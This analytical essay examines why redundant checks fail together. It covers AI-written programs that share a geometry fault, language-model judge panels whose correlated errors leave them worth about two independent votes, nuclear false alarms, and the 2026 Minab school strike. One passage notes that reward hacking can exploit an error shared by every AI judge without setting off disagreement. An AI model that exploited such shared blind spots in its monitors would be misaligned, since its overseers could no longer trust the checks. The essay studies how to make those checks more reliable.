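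There were 429 joint failures, 3.7 times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, against about ten times in 1986. This comparison understates how closely the agents' failures are linked, because one program failed 10,469 times. A program that fails so often will sometimes fail alongside others by chance, and this one accounts for most of the 115 expected joint failures. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31, while the observed number is still 429, or 14 times as many.

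Nearly all of these joint failures come from one group of programs. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. More than one program failed on only ten other cases.

### A circle that is too large

The shared failures were concentrated in conditions 9 and 14. Condition 9 is true if some three echoes, spaced a set number of places apart in the track, cannot all fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 also requires some three echoes with the same spacing to fit inside a circle of a second radius. A program therefore has to find the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest circle that contains three points.

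Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. If one angle is larger, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle can be much bigger. For echoes at (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the echoes fit and condition 9 is false, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports it as true.

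On condition 9, this mistake can only push the decision towards launching. The program joins conditions with AND and OR, so turning a false condition into a true one can unlock the button but never lock it. On condition 14, the mistake can push the decision either way, because the second part requires the echoes to fit.

Condition 2 applies the same test to three consecutive echoes but caused much less trouble. One possible reason is that a track with 50 echoes contains 48 sets of three consecutive echoes. If any set really doesn't fit, the condition is true, and a mistake about another set has no effect. With widely spaced echoes, there may be only one set to test, so a mistake about it changes the answer.

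The same fault appeared across programming languages and coding tools. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same cases in 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages and in 87 of 158 pairs from different tools. The counts imply that the fault was in 8 of 17 Rust programs, 5 of 13 Pascal programs and 5 of 18 Python programs. We would expect this of a mistake in geometry, since the same wrong formula can be written in any language. The models also learned from overlapping training data, which may have led many of them to the same formula.

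All 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex, which ran several versions of GPT-5, avoided the fault and got through the million cases without a failure. In this experiment, choosing the right maker therefore prevented failures better than mixing makers. A vote among three Codex programs would not have failed on any of these cases. With one Codex program and two others picked at random, there would have been a 23% chance that both others had the shared fault and outvoted the Codex program. However, a buyer could learn which maker to choose only by testing the programs against a reliable reference, and that maker's programs might share a different mistake on another task.

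Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is fair for conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles. The specification allows a program to measure an angle in either direction, and the two choices can give different answers when numbers are compared to only six digits. Programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason, much as the four students had with their cosines. But the wording of condition 9 is clear. It concerns whether the points fit inside a circle of a given size and doesn't mention a circle that passes through them. The agents misunderstood the geometry, though a clearer definition might have helped.

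More testing would also have helped. A program with the circle fault fails about once in 2,400 random cases, so it has a 92% chance of passing 200 of them. About 7,150 cases would expose the fault with 95% probability. Running that many is easy for a short program with a reference to check against, which partly supports the critics who thought 200 cases were too few. It is much harder when human experts have to supply the right answers, as they would for a check that judges whether a building is a clinic.

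### How much did voting help?

Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They conclude that having coding agents write several versions of a program is a useful engineering strategy.

Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all failures. Two better programs can outvote it on nearly all of those failures. Littlewood and colleagues made the same adjustment to the 1986 data by removing its worst program.

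| Programs | Average failures, one program | Average failures, majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Students, without the worst | 354 | 32 | 11 times |
| AI agents, all 48 | 387 | 131 | 3.0 times |
| AI agents, without the worst | 173 | 123 | 1.4 times |

Voting protects against one very bad program, which is useful because a buyer can't always tell which program that is. The bad program had passed the 200-case acceptance test, although a program that fails 1% of cases has only about a 12% chance of doing so. A longer acceptance test would also protect against such an unlucky purchase. With the worst program excluded, voting removes fewer than a third of the agents' failures.

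The reason is that so many programs share the circle fault. A vote of three fails on the 419 cases whenever at least two of its members have the fault. With 18 faulty programs out of 48, this happens in 31% of groups, while a single program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of having the fault. A vote of five would reduce the share of failing groups only to 27%. The most widespread fault that Bishop counted, found in 4 of the 27 student programs, causes about 5% of groups of three to fail.

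Hatton had expected the advantage of using several versions of a program instead of one to grow as software improved. In these experiments, the advantage was smaller for better programs because their remaining mistakes were more alike. The experiments used one specification, so they are evidence against Hatton's expectation as a general rule, but they don't show that the opposite is generally true.

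If stopping is safe, comparing two programs and stopping when they disagree works better than voting. In 14% of pairs, both programs have the circle fault and would probably agree on the wrong answer. In the other pairs, at least one program would get the 419 cases right or fail elsewhere, so disagreement would usually reveal the fault.

These figures don't measure how often a program would wrongly launch or hold back. In both experiments, a failure meant that any of the 241 outputs was wrong, and many wrong outputs leave the decision unchanged. In the earlier example with three conditions, the button stayed locked because Leftward was false. A program that also wrongly reported Distance as false would count as a failure, but the button would still stay locked. Neither experiment's published results count wrong launches separately.

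Ron and colleagues also generated only one program from each configuration, so another run could give different counts. The specification has been public since 1986, and the models may have seen it or solutions to it in training. Newer models may no longer make the circle mistake, although that alone wouldn't make their remaining mistakes independent.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification could be unusual, and the many OR connectors in this one may exaggerate how often programs fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks. They took 224 problems from programming contests, leaving out those that nearly every program solved or failed. Twelve AI models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt: a plain request for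 a solution, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional approach. The models made five attempts at each combination, which gave 900 programs per problem.

The researchers discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41%. They ran the rest on ten ordinary test cases per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. For each pair of programs that made mistakes, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each had failed. On average, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected on ordinary cases, and 72% did so on edge cases.

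This comparison treats all tests within each group as equally difficult. Some of the measured correlation therefore comes from difficult tests that many programs fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The correlation still matters to a designer, because a vote fails in the same way whether the cause is a shared habit or a hard case.

Voting raised reliability only a little, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with a vote of three and 0.91 with a vote of five. Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as the share of programs, or groups of programs, that pass every test for a problem. They also calculated how much voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently, and what share of that gain it achieved.

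| What the versions had in common | Three versions: all the same | Three versions: mixed | Five versions: all the same | Five versions: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models made the largest difference. Each of the twelve gained a larger share from voting with other models than from voting with more copies of itself. Changing the language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all, even though one prompt asked for unusual solutions. A military developer who asks one model for three versions, each with different instructions, should therefore expect little protection from the different wording.

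Groups from a single model were still more reliable overall, at 0.92 for three versions against 0.90 for mixed groups. Nogueira and colleagues say this is because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The table accounts for this by comparing each group with what its own members could have achieved.

The quality of the individual models still matters to a buyer. The most effective pairing for voting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. But GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and no combination beat it. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Adding a weaker model to a strong one can make the answers more varied without improving the final answer, as with the Codex programs.

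Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 of the problems to find out why they failed. On one problem, which asked whether matching values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. On those tests, a vote among the programs could still benefit from the different patterns. But inputs that exposed the shared flaw more often would make many of the programs fail together, so checks that look diverse in testing may be much less diverse against an opponent who finds such inputs.

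The twelve models did not include the largest available at the time, and several were small or already old. The stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, which suggests that newer models might share fewer mistakes. However, programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests, especially the edge cases. Contest problems have exact specifications and one correct behaviour, so they leave out the ambiguity that causes shared errors in larger projects. Nogueira and colleagues therefore regard them as a favourable setting for independence, but the programs still fell well short of independence.

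## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

The shared faults in AI-written code don't show whether AI models also make the same mistakes when they serve as checks, for example when they judge whether a report supports a claim. Using models from several companies, the usual way to make their errors differ, helps a little, but the models still err on the same cases far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In two studies, one of nine models and one of 32, the whole panel was equivalent to only about two independent models.

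### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions. They used two public collections of answers, one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and one from Stanford's Helm benchmark (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

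| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

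On Helm, higher accuracy raised agreement between models about six times as much as a shared developer did. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get models that make much the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

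Two AI products with different names may not differ much. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the agreement between accurate models, since good models would all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a different task, in which 15 models made rough numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of reference answers that an audit flagged as possibly wrong changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

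The link between accuracy and shared mistakes may not hold for every kind of check, since Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite with programming problems.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so what matters is how often models err on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven makers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

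The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. It would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if both models erred on exactly the same items. For a panel of n judges, the effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

With n = 9 and φ = 0.391, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18. At this φ, adding more judges can't raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

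| Average error correlation φ | 3 judges | 9 judges | Any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula describes how much averaging reduces the variability of a panel's verdict, so it can overstate the number of effective checks in a series arrangement, where a false approval requires every check to err. In the earlier example of two checks with the same hard cases, φ is about 0.5 and the formula gives 1.34 effective checks, but counting the wrong strikes that both approve gave only 1.13.

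All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would happen on about one item in 25,000, so a set of 1,000 would probably contain none. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. Nine approvals would still give a commander good reason to feel confident, but much less than nine independent approvals would.

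The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, but Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar sets of items, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or combining votes in other standard ways, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

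Many of the test sentences were ambiguous, which could make the judges look more alike than they would on clear cases. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges. In a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and was worth 1.99 independent judges.

Larger panels did little better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same kinds of task. In the estimation study, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 models worth 1.65 effective votes.

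Adding judges can still make the answers look more reliable. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates random noise, which averages out, from bias that the judges share. If the biases of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their verdicts reduces bias only about as well as using 1.1 independent judges would, but it cuts the noise to 0.29 of a single judge's. The combined verdict would vary much less from one trial to the next but would be almost as biased as one judge's.

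### Forecasts and the trouble with one number

Some military judgements are more like forecasts than reading tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an event would happen before a certain date. These models are now well behind the newest versions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes they had probably seen in training. By the formula, a correlation of 0.77 makes the three models worth 1.18 independent forecasters.

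Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. As a result, the correlation overstates how similarly the models reason. Suppose two models have no information about the events and give each one a 50% chance. Both forecasts are 0.5 too low when an event happens and 0.5 too high when it doesn't, so their errors match perfectly. Part of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were.

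However, all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove this shared bias.

The measured correlation between two particular makers' models also varies widely from study to study. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 62 tasks. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.60, and in Spiro's forecasts theirs was 0.74. The versions, tasks and ways of measuring error all differed, so these results don't show which difference mattered. A low correlation on one task doesn't guarantee a low correlation on another, so a command would need to measure it on the question its models will answer.

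### What a second maker adds

Changing makers can lower the correlation and still prevent few joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. Like Eckhardt and Lee, they separate the overlap expected by chance from the extra overlap due to correlation. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is

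p² + φp(1 − p).

One study tested 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. A simple classifier, called a probe, read each model's verdict on a claim from the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

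The formula shows how this depends on the models' quality. The table compares a pair that each accept 20% of false claims with a pair that each accept 0.5%.

| | Both accept, if each errs on 20% | Both accept, if each errs on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.36 | 9.8% | 0.18% |
| Correlation cut to 0.26 | 8.2% | 0.13% |
| Correlation of 0.36, error rates cut by a quarter | 6.8% | 0.14% |
| Independent errors | 4.0% | 0.0025% |

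For the weaker pair, cutting the error rates by a quarter helps about twice as much as lowering the correlation. For the better pair, the two changes help about equally, and correlation accounts for nearly all the joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues' finding that a second family adds little may therefore not hold for checks that are already very accurate.

Using probes to read the models' internal activity, instead of relying on their written answers, also reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the written answers.

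They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which would be useful in a war. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "this building is a clinic" and "this building is not a clinic". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in writing were false, and this test alone proved lower bounds of 2% to 11%. The test can't detect an error that both models make consistently, such as always calling the clinic a barracks.

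### The limit on voting

If every model gets a question wrong, no vote among them can get it right. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the accuracy of any system that picks one of its members' answers therefore can't exceed 100% minus the share of questions that all the members get wrong.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have scored no more than 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

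Pairwise correlations between AI models don't reveal this ceiling. A standard statistical model based on them predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the actual share. Its predictions were accurate for pairs but got worse as the group grew.

How often each pair of checks fails together doesn't determine how often all of them do. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of wrong strike and three checks, each of which approves two kinds, with exactly one kind in common between any two checks. Each pair then approves a quarter of wrong strikes, just as two independent checks would, so the pairwise correlations are zero. If every pair has the same kind in common, all three checks approve that kind and a quarter of wrong strikes get through. If each pair has a different kind in common, no wrong strike gets all three approvals. Only a test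 of all three checks together can distinguish the two cases.

Question format also affects the ceiling. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the answer options, and every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. When there are only a few options, some model in a large group is likely to pick the right one, even if only by luck.

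A majority vote can miss many questions that at least one model answers correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one was right on 98.4% of them. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A command that polled several models for legal advice could therefore get worse answers than if it used only the best one, but it would have to test them well enough to know which was best.

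### What has made errors less alike

Using different models works better than asking the same one repeatedly. In the estimation study, the error correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three different models of similar quality. The mixed group was right more often, by 2.7 percentage points on average. But the models have to be about equally good. Across all groups of three drawn from 15 models of varying quality, a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one.

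Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options or adding randomness to the answers made little difference in Kohli's panel, leaving the effective number of judges between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing only the best model from each maker lowered it to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

Choosing models by how they behave has worked better than choosing them by maker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models structured their answers to open-ended prompts, then formed panels of five from the models whose answers differed most in structure. With a majority vote, these panels got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar ability. The gain was small, partly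 because the available models differed so little. When four of the five models had to agree, the selected panels mainly left more questions unanswered.

Li and colleagues improved panels of five and seven models by replacing at most two members. They removed strong models that duplicated one another and added models that ranked 15th or lower for accuracy. The panels' effective size, in a comparison with human annotators, rose by 25% to 56%, and their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reached a similar result with 15 forecasting models. A program that learned to combine their forecasts gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' and hardly favoured the more accurate ones.

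Differences in caution may also help. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checker from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the original judge. It did help to pair a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one. The comparison involved only two judges and six arrangements, so this result needs further testing before it guides which models to buy.

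### From quizzes to targets

Most of these results come from written questions with known answers, whereas a targeting model has to recognise objects in poor images. Image models have shared errors in similar ways, so the broader finding probably applies to targeting too, although the exact correlations probably don't.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74, and changing the design of one network hardly affected it. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66.

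Showing each network a different view had a larger effect. When five networks saw the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, their average error correlation was about 0.25. That is low compared with the language models above, but still high for a safety system. If two image checks each approve 1 wrong strike in 1,000 and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both will approve about 1 wrong strike in 4,000, compared with 1 in a million if their errors were independent.

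Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make networks err differently by penalising shared errors in training. In a group of five, this lowered the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.43, but the accuracy of the worst network fell from 92% to 39%, so a check can differ from the others simply because it is less accurate.

These networks were small and did easy tasks, so they are weak evidence about modern military systems. Testing several detectors on the same battlefield images would give better evidence. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, which is how much of each image all the detectors get wrong, averaged over all the images.

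Different mistakes help little when every model is inaccurate on the actual images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested three general-purpose detectors on aerial pictures, and each found less than 4% of the objects. Even if no two detectors had found the same object, together they would have found less than 12%.

An opponent can make shared errors much more damaging, because deception that fools one model often fools others. In Kohli's panel, a judge was wrong about 32% of the time overall, but about 59% of the time on items that another judge had got wrong. Those items weren't chosen to deceive anyone. An enemy would look for cases that defeat every check and use them repeatedly, so failure rates measured on random cases understate the risk. Adding more models with the same weakness doesn't reduce it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026)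 shows that an error common to all judges survives averaging and can leave them in close agreement, so the checks may give no warning.

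## What happens when every check relies on the same data?

Checks with different designs, makers and staff can still fail together if they all rely on the same data. If the data is wrong, more checks that rely on it add no protection. Three false alarms of nuclear attack between 1979 and 1983 ended safely because someone had other evidence, which the error hadn't affected. Before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, people reviewed the target several times, but apparently nobody with the power to stop the strike compared the database entry with the building as it then stood.

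### Two kinds of sensor

American warning officers look for detections from two physically different kinds of sensor before they treat a missile attack as confirmed, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Ground-based radars pick up radio echoes from the missile or its warheads once these rise above the horizon. The two sensors are redundant checks in series because both are used to determine whether missiles are on their way.

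Sensors that use different physics seldom fail on the same cases. Sunlight can register as rocket exhaust on an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer misidentified them as missiles. A second radar of the same type might have made the same mistake, but an infrared satellite, had one been in service, would have detected no exhaust.

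However, confirmation from a second sensor takes time. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, and the radars may not detect it until many minutes after the satellites do, so waiting for them uses up much of the time a president would have to decide. An attacker might also destroy or jam a radar, so a real attack could lack confirmation. When the second detection is missing, officers therefore doubt the warning but don't rule out an attack.

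The rule also covers only the sensors. The satellites and radars may share the computers, communication lines and displays that carry their data to the people who decide. Both American false alarms began in that equipment.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. The screens matched because they all received the same false data, from a simulated attack that had entered the computer handling live warnings. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that they had detected nothing, and ended the alarm after about six minutes. NORAD later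 built a separate testing site to keep simulated attacks out of the live system.

On 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed missiles coming from submarines, and bomber crews started their engines. The missile counts changed without any pattern and didn't match those at the Pentagon, while NORAD's own screens and sensors showed no attack. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap chip in a device that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To show that the lines were working, the device constantly sent messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and added automatic checks for transmission errors.

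On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system falsely indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told the BBC in 2013 that an alert had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and that the system gave this one its highest reliability rating. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like rocket exhaust. If the automatic checks all used the same satellite signal, they could do little to catch the error, however many there were.

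Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed a launch. The radars would have needed several more minutes to detect anything, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence when he decided and became strong evidence only afterwards.

| False alarm | What was shared | What was separate | What stopped the error |
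|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, simulated attack | The computer data behind the screens at several command posts | The satellite and radar stations | Officers contacted the stations directly |
| 1980, faulty chip | The device that sent messages to other command posts | NORAD's own screens and the sensors | The screens disagreed, and the sensors showed no attack |
| 1983, sunlight on clouds | The satellite signal | Ground radars and Petrov's own knowledge | Petrov judged the alarm false |

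More officers watching the same screens would not have corrected any of these errors. The 1979 screens were especially misleading because they matched. An officer at the Pentagon who called Strategic Air Command to check would have heard that its screens showed the attack too.

These alarms are weaker evidence that such systems are safe overall. Petrov later said he had not been certain, and another officer might have reported an attack. The American cases support the two-sensor rule more directly, because officers could check the sensors without going through the faulty equipment.

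### AI in nuclear warning

Most official statements on AI and nuclear weapons are about who makes the final decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law passed the next month made it policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for a person to act before a president's order takes effect. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions but would keep it subordinate to people.

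Human control does not guarantee independent confirmation. Suppose one AI system merges satellite and radar data and shows a president a single assessment that an attack is 95% likely. The president still decides, but both sensors' data have passed through one model, which plays much the same role as the computer that failed in 1979. A safer design would process the two kinds of data separately and let officers see each result before anyone merges them.

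Even separate models could share training data. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train warning models partly on simulations. If they train the satellite model and the radar model on the same simulated attacks, a wrong assumption in the simulation could cause errors in both. A designer would need to use separate training data as well as separate sensors.

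AI could also strengthen confirmation by checking for inconsistencies. A program that compared the messages leaving NORAD with those arriving elsewhere would have detected the 1980 fault within seconds. But it would have needed its own connection to the original data, because if it had received only the corrupted messages, it would have had nothing to compare them with.

### The strike on the school in Minab

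On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

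There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 168 people killed, most of them children, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, also cites Iranian state media but gives the toll as 168 children and 14 adults. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News account in Global Issues, puts the number of children killed at about 120.

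The Pentagon has not published its findings, so much of the evidence about what went wrong comes from unnamed officials. An initial military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. Reuters first reported this on 5 March, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) repeated it in July. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then led a fuller investigation. According to Cohen, the officer submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it.

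In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Crust News (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026) relays this account and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called for its release, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). On 20 October, Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out "when the time comes", according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (*Хегсет*, 2026).

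### An old entry and a lost note

The target record behind the Minab school strike was once correct. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Just Security also lists the school's painted sports field, blue and pink walls, playgrounds and long-standing online presence. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still classified the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used those data to set the strike's coordinates without checking them against current images.

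At least one intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

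The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that a separate surveillance tool detected changes at the site, but the findings didn't reach the database. This may be another account of the 2019 note rather than a second missed warning.

The analyst's note was the kind of independent check that the two-sensor rule is meant to provide. It correctly identified the building, using evidence newer than the database entry. But the command had no way to combine the note with the other answers, so it had no more effect than a pair of conditions marked "not used" in the Launch Interceptor Program. A second analyst making the same observation in the same tool would not have changed the outcome.

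### Warnings to check again

According to The New Arab, the Pentagon's platform for developing targets displayed alerts for users to verify outdated intelligence again. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", because commanders were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

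An alert about the age of an entry checks the data that the other checks rely on. It can show that nobody has reviewed the entry recently, but not that the building is a school. Of the publicly described safeguards, this alert came closest to stopping the strike, because it appeared where people developed the targets. However, it was advisory, and commanders could proceed without learning anything new about the building.

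They may have done so because, when a large share of targets carry a warning, refusing them all would block many correct strikes. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 targets carry a warning and that 5 of these are civilian buildings. Refusing all 400 would prevent 5 wrong strikes but also stop 395 correct ones. Rechecking all 400 would be much better. At half an hour each, this would take 200 hours, or ten hours each for 20 analysts.

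A planner can also move a doubtful building to the second day's list. Some targets lose their value if the enemy has time to evacuate them, which is a reason not to delay. That reason is weaker for a building that planners have had in a database for more than ten years, since they could have checked it before the war.

### Pictures that nobody compared

Planners used images that were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. If so, the images dated from about 2019, three years after satellite images showed the fence, and should have shown that the school was separate from the base. The problem would then be that nobody with authority over the target compared the images with the entry, or that someone did and still didn't recognise a school.

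New images help only if the person studying them can overrule the entry. An analyst who sees the label "naval facility" first may interpret a playground as an exercise yard. It would be better to show the analyst the image without the label and ask what the building is used for. The command could then compare the analyst's answer with the label and refer any conflict to someone else. This would keep the two separate, much as warning officers keep satellite and radar detections separate.

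The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would add evidence that didn't come from the military's database. Public maps have their own errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. But if a mismatch only prompts another look, a false label would usually just take up some analyst time and cause a delay.

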